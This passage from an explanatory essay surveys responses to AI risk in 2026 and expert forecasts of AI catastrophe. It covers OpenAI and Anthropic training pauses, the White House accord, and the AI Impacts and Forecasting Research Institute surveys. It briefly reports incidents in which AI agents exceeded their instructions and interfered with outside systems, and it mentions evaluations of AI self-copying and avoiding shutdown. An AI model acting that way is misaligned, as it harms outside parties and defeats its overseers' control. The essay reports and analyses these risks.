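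The defender can add that resistance would have to succeed in many places. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might keep that influence at home but lose ground to countries that took the benefits. Jedlička's point about divergent institutions is the natural response, since the loss would not be global if even a few countries stayed under human control, though those countries would still have to defend themselves.

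Both sides agree that the outcome is open. Kulveit and colleagues write that people can still intervene, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, legal limits on what AI may decide, and AI delegates to argue for people's interests. If people acted on their warning and avoided the danger, the paper would be a self-defeating prophecy in Jedlička's sense.

### How governments and companies responded in 2026

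In 2026 several AI agents exceeded their instructions and interfered with outside computer systems, and the companies running them came under pressure to slow down. In August OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August.

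On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for AI companies to admit outside assessors and coordinate with each other, and for countries to cooperate. Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit assessors. Later that month OpenAI paused training again. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it might have to stop again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*.

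Anthropic went further on 30 November. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It also reports that a November study by METR found AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

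Governments were divided. Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI risks, but The Insider reports that Trump thought the fears were exaggerated and planned no restrictions himself. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported at the time that nobody can enforce it in court.

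The position in early December was as follows:

| Response | Does it bind? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | No | The company decides when to resume |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | No | Delay lasts until January or longer |
| White House accord | No | Signed in September |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses of AI | Yes, but postponed | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
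| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The binding rules vary greatly in strength. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or 1.5 billion dollars for a company with sales of 50 billion. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and can fine them up to a million dollars per violation. Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so a fine of a million would hardly affect it. New York's law is similar to California's, and neither state requires developers to slow down.

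Amodei thinks voluntary steps are not enough. In his November essay, he asked for a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks before each new training run and allowing a regulator to ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. UA.News reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. Both were still proposals by early December.

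Jedlička can claim some support from this. Amodei said that Anthropic's models could not yet create their successors without people, and that the waiting period was meant to prevent a runaway. So the company changed its behaviour because it expected full recursive self-improvement. The two companies' statements also suggest that they would prefer joint restraint to a race, like the reluctant companies in the calculation, though a company in the lead has a commercial interest in saying so.

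But this was not yet a social singularity by his own standard. A six-week delay makes a model arrive later but doesn't change what the company is trying to build, and smaller research projects continued during it. The 14-day waiting period could matter more. It lengthens the cycle by about 12 per cent if a new generation arrives every four months, but would lengthen it by nearly half if generations started to arrive every month. It works like the minimum generation time in Ord's mathematics, except that Anthropic can remove it at any time.

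Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and rivals, which is what Kulveit and his colleagues would predict.

Nearly all these measures are also aimed at machines that escape or misbehave, and would do little for people whose work and opinions institutions no longer needed. The main exception is the European Union's rules for high-risk uses, which require that a person be able to oversee and overrule AI systems used in hiring, education, policing and the courts. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards were not ready and it wanted to reduce the burden on business. The EU's legislators agreed, postponing the requirement for human oversight.

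## How likely do researchers and forecasters think catastrophe is?

The companies that slowed down in 2026 acted on their own leaders' estimates of the danger. AI Impacts has collected estimates from a much wider group since 2016 by surveying researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the latest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published in September 2026.

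*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes a survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at any of five conferences or in one journal. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

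In the 2023 round, answers to the same question had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates can produce a gap of that size. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2.

The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two points. A fairly small shift in opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when the share answering 10 or more passes one half. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that this share was between a third and a half, depending on the question. In the latest round it was 51 per cent.

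### Hope and fear in the same people

AI Impacts also asks researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, a condition it calls high-level machine intelligence. The researchers then divide 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023, 68.3 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5 per cent.

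Nearly half of the researchers who leaned towards good outcomes still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. It would be accurate to report either that most AI researchers are optimists or that most see a real danger of extinction.

Earlier surveys do not show a steady rise in fear. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a chance of about one in three that the development would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But some of the respondents came from conferences on general AI and the philosophy of AI, whose attendees had probably thought more about such dangers. AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, had medians of 10 per cent for a bad outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one. A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had medians of 10 and 2 per cent.

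### Do they expect an intelligence explosion?

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at every task within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 10 per cent, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median for explosive technological improvement worldwide in the same two years was 20 per cent, with the middle half of answers between 5 and 50 per cent. The second figure can reasonably be higher because a huge number of machines no cleverer than people might still speed up technology enormously.

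Those answers are old, and researchers can now observe something like a feedback loop in AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This may be because company staff know more about unreleased systems, or because people who expect explosive growth are more likely to join those companies. The interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

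The most common worries in the interviews were concentration of power and rapid progress behind closed doors. An obedient machine could cause both. But Douglas and Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and 25 interviews are too few to show how common a view is.

The 103 researchers polled by the website Cybernews in October 2026 disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 per cent thought it already existed and 35 per cent thought it was three to 25 years away. The poll defined it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which continues the process with little human help. Much of the disagreement could come from different readings of "little human help".

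### Specialists against superforecasters

AI researchers' knowledge of AI does not make them good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can make better predictions, ran a tournament for specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and for *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the 169 participants had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

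*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, counting all causes, the median specialist put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of human extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

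The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower numbers because of their record. Both groups did badly on AI. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent, to the AI advances that then happened. One of these advances was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

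So the specialists underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' view of AI risk, especially if they thought the risk was low because they expected progress to be slow. But there were only a few questions about progress, and one unexpectedly fast trend could have made all the answers wrong. Predicting a test score is also very different from predicting what a machine will do with its abilities.

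### When, more than whether

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, published in 2024, describes a study that brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, in the spring of 2023. The concerned group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. After long discussions, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

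The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. They disagreed more broadly about how the world changes, and no single event in the next few years was likely to settle that.

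The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. But they differed enormously on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics therefore thought that advanced AI could do harm, but that humanity had centuries to prepare. Some of the agreement may come from the wording, though, because the thousand-year question also counted large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. Someone could expect one of these outcomes and still think extinction very unlikely.

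### What counts as a catastrophe?

The word "catastrophe" covers very different events in these studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets the lowest threshold, at more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. An AI accident as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which caused more than 100 billion dollars of damage, would meet it. The study recruited 272 experts in 37 countries with experience in assessing or governing the harms of AI. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent if nobody adds more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

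| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | No date | 10% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 1% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
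| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Risk experts, 2026 | A million deaths or $100 billion lost through AI | Within five years | 10% |

The two 10 per cent figures are for very different events. One is the end of humanity and the other is damage the size of a large insurance claim, so a headline that combined them would be misleading.

Even small changes of wording affect the estimates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers in 2023 answered several versions of the extinction question. The median was 10 per cent for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI, and 5 per cent for all the others. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent had to reconcile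 the answers. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to imagine.

The largest effect is on dates. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their date was 2098. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. Instead they are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large.

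A report from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel on AI, which began in 2025, originally presented 23 per cent as the probability of a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel had instead predicted what share of its own members would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to what had happened. A member who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The institute corrected the report.

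### Do they ask whether institutions survive?

In most of these questions, respondents rate how good or bad the outcome would be. Someone who expects wage labour and parliaments to disappear and life to improve would answer "extremely good", as would someone who expects better medicines and otherwise much the same world, so the surveys cannot distinguish them.

The phrase "permanent and severe disempowerment" comes closest, but the same question also covers extinction. It is also unclear whether the phrase would include Moravec's pensioners, who have everything they need but have lost all influence. Two researchers who expect exactly the same future might disagree about whether it is a catastrophe or a success.

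AI Impacts also asks researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, including several that involve institutions. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, 77 per cent thought large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70 per cent thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people, and of growing inequality. Only 46 per cent thought so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. More researchers were therefore worried about harm to public life than about an AI takeover. But these answers don't measure how likely they think each scenario is. People may be very concerned about manipulated elections and still expect elections to continue, or less concerned about a takeover because they think it unlikely, however terrible it would be.

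The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel more directly about social effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10 per cent. This measure covers only hours that people are still paid to work, so the figure could be the same whether AI was making workers more valuable or employers were about to stop hiring them.

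Forecasts of labour's share of national income in 2050, and of how much government revenue still comes from taxing wages, would be much more informative about the future of wage labour and income tax. Forecasters could make them without deciding whether the changes were good.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to its latest survey did not answer. This could skew the results if worried researchers were keener to reply, or if sceptical ones were keener to correct them. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 round for this bias in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics such as where people work, but they could not compare opinions, because nobody knows what the people who did not reply think.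 Portfolio adds that the latest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

Self-selection can have a large effect on survey estimates. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Their median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to come, and partly to changes in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

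Some people decline to give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate. A median leaves out that third group, so it can make a field look more confident than it is.

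Experts have also changed their timelines. In 2022, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2059, and a year later they said 2047. A forecast that moves by twelve years in one year was probably never precise, but the change shows that researchers respond to evidence, because AI had visibly improved in between.

Weather forecasters improve because they get a result every day and can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days when they said 10 per cent. People who forecast extinction can't do this, because nobody has a record of past encounters with superhuman machines. Even reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe would do little to show whose forecast was better. If you now find the concerned group's 20 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent equally credible, your confidence in the sceptics should then rise from 50 per cent to only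 about 56, because the concerned group also gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance.
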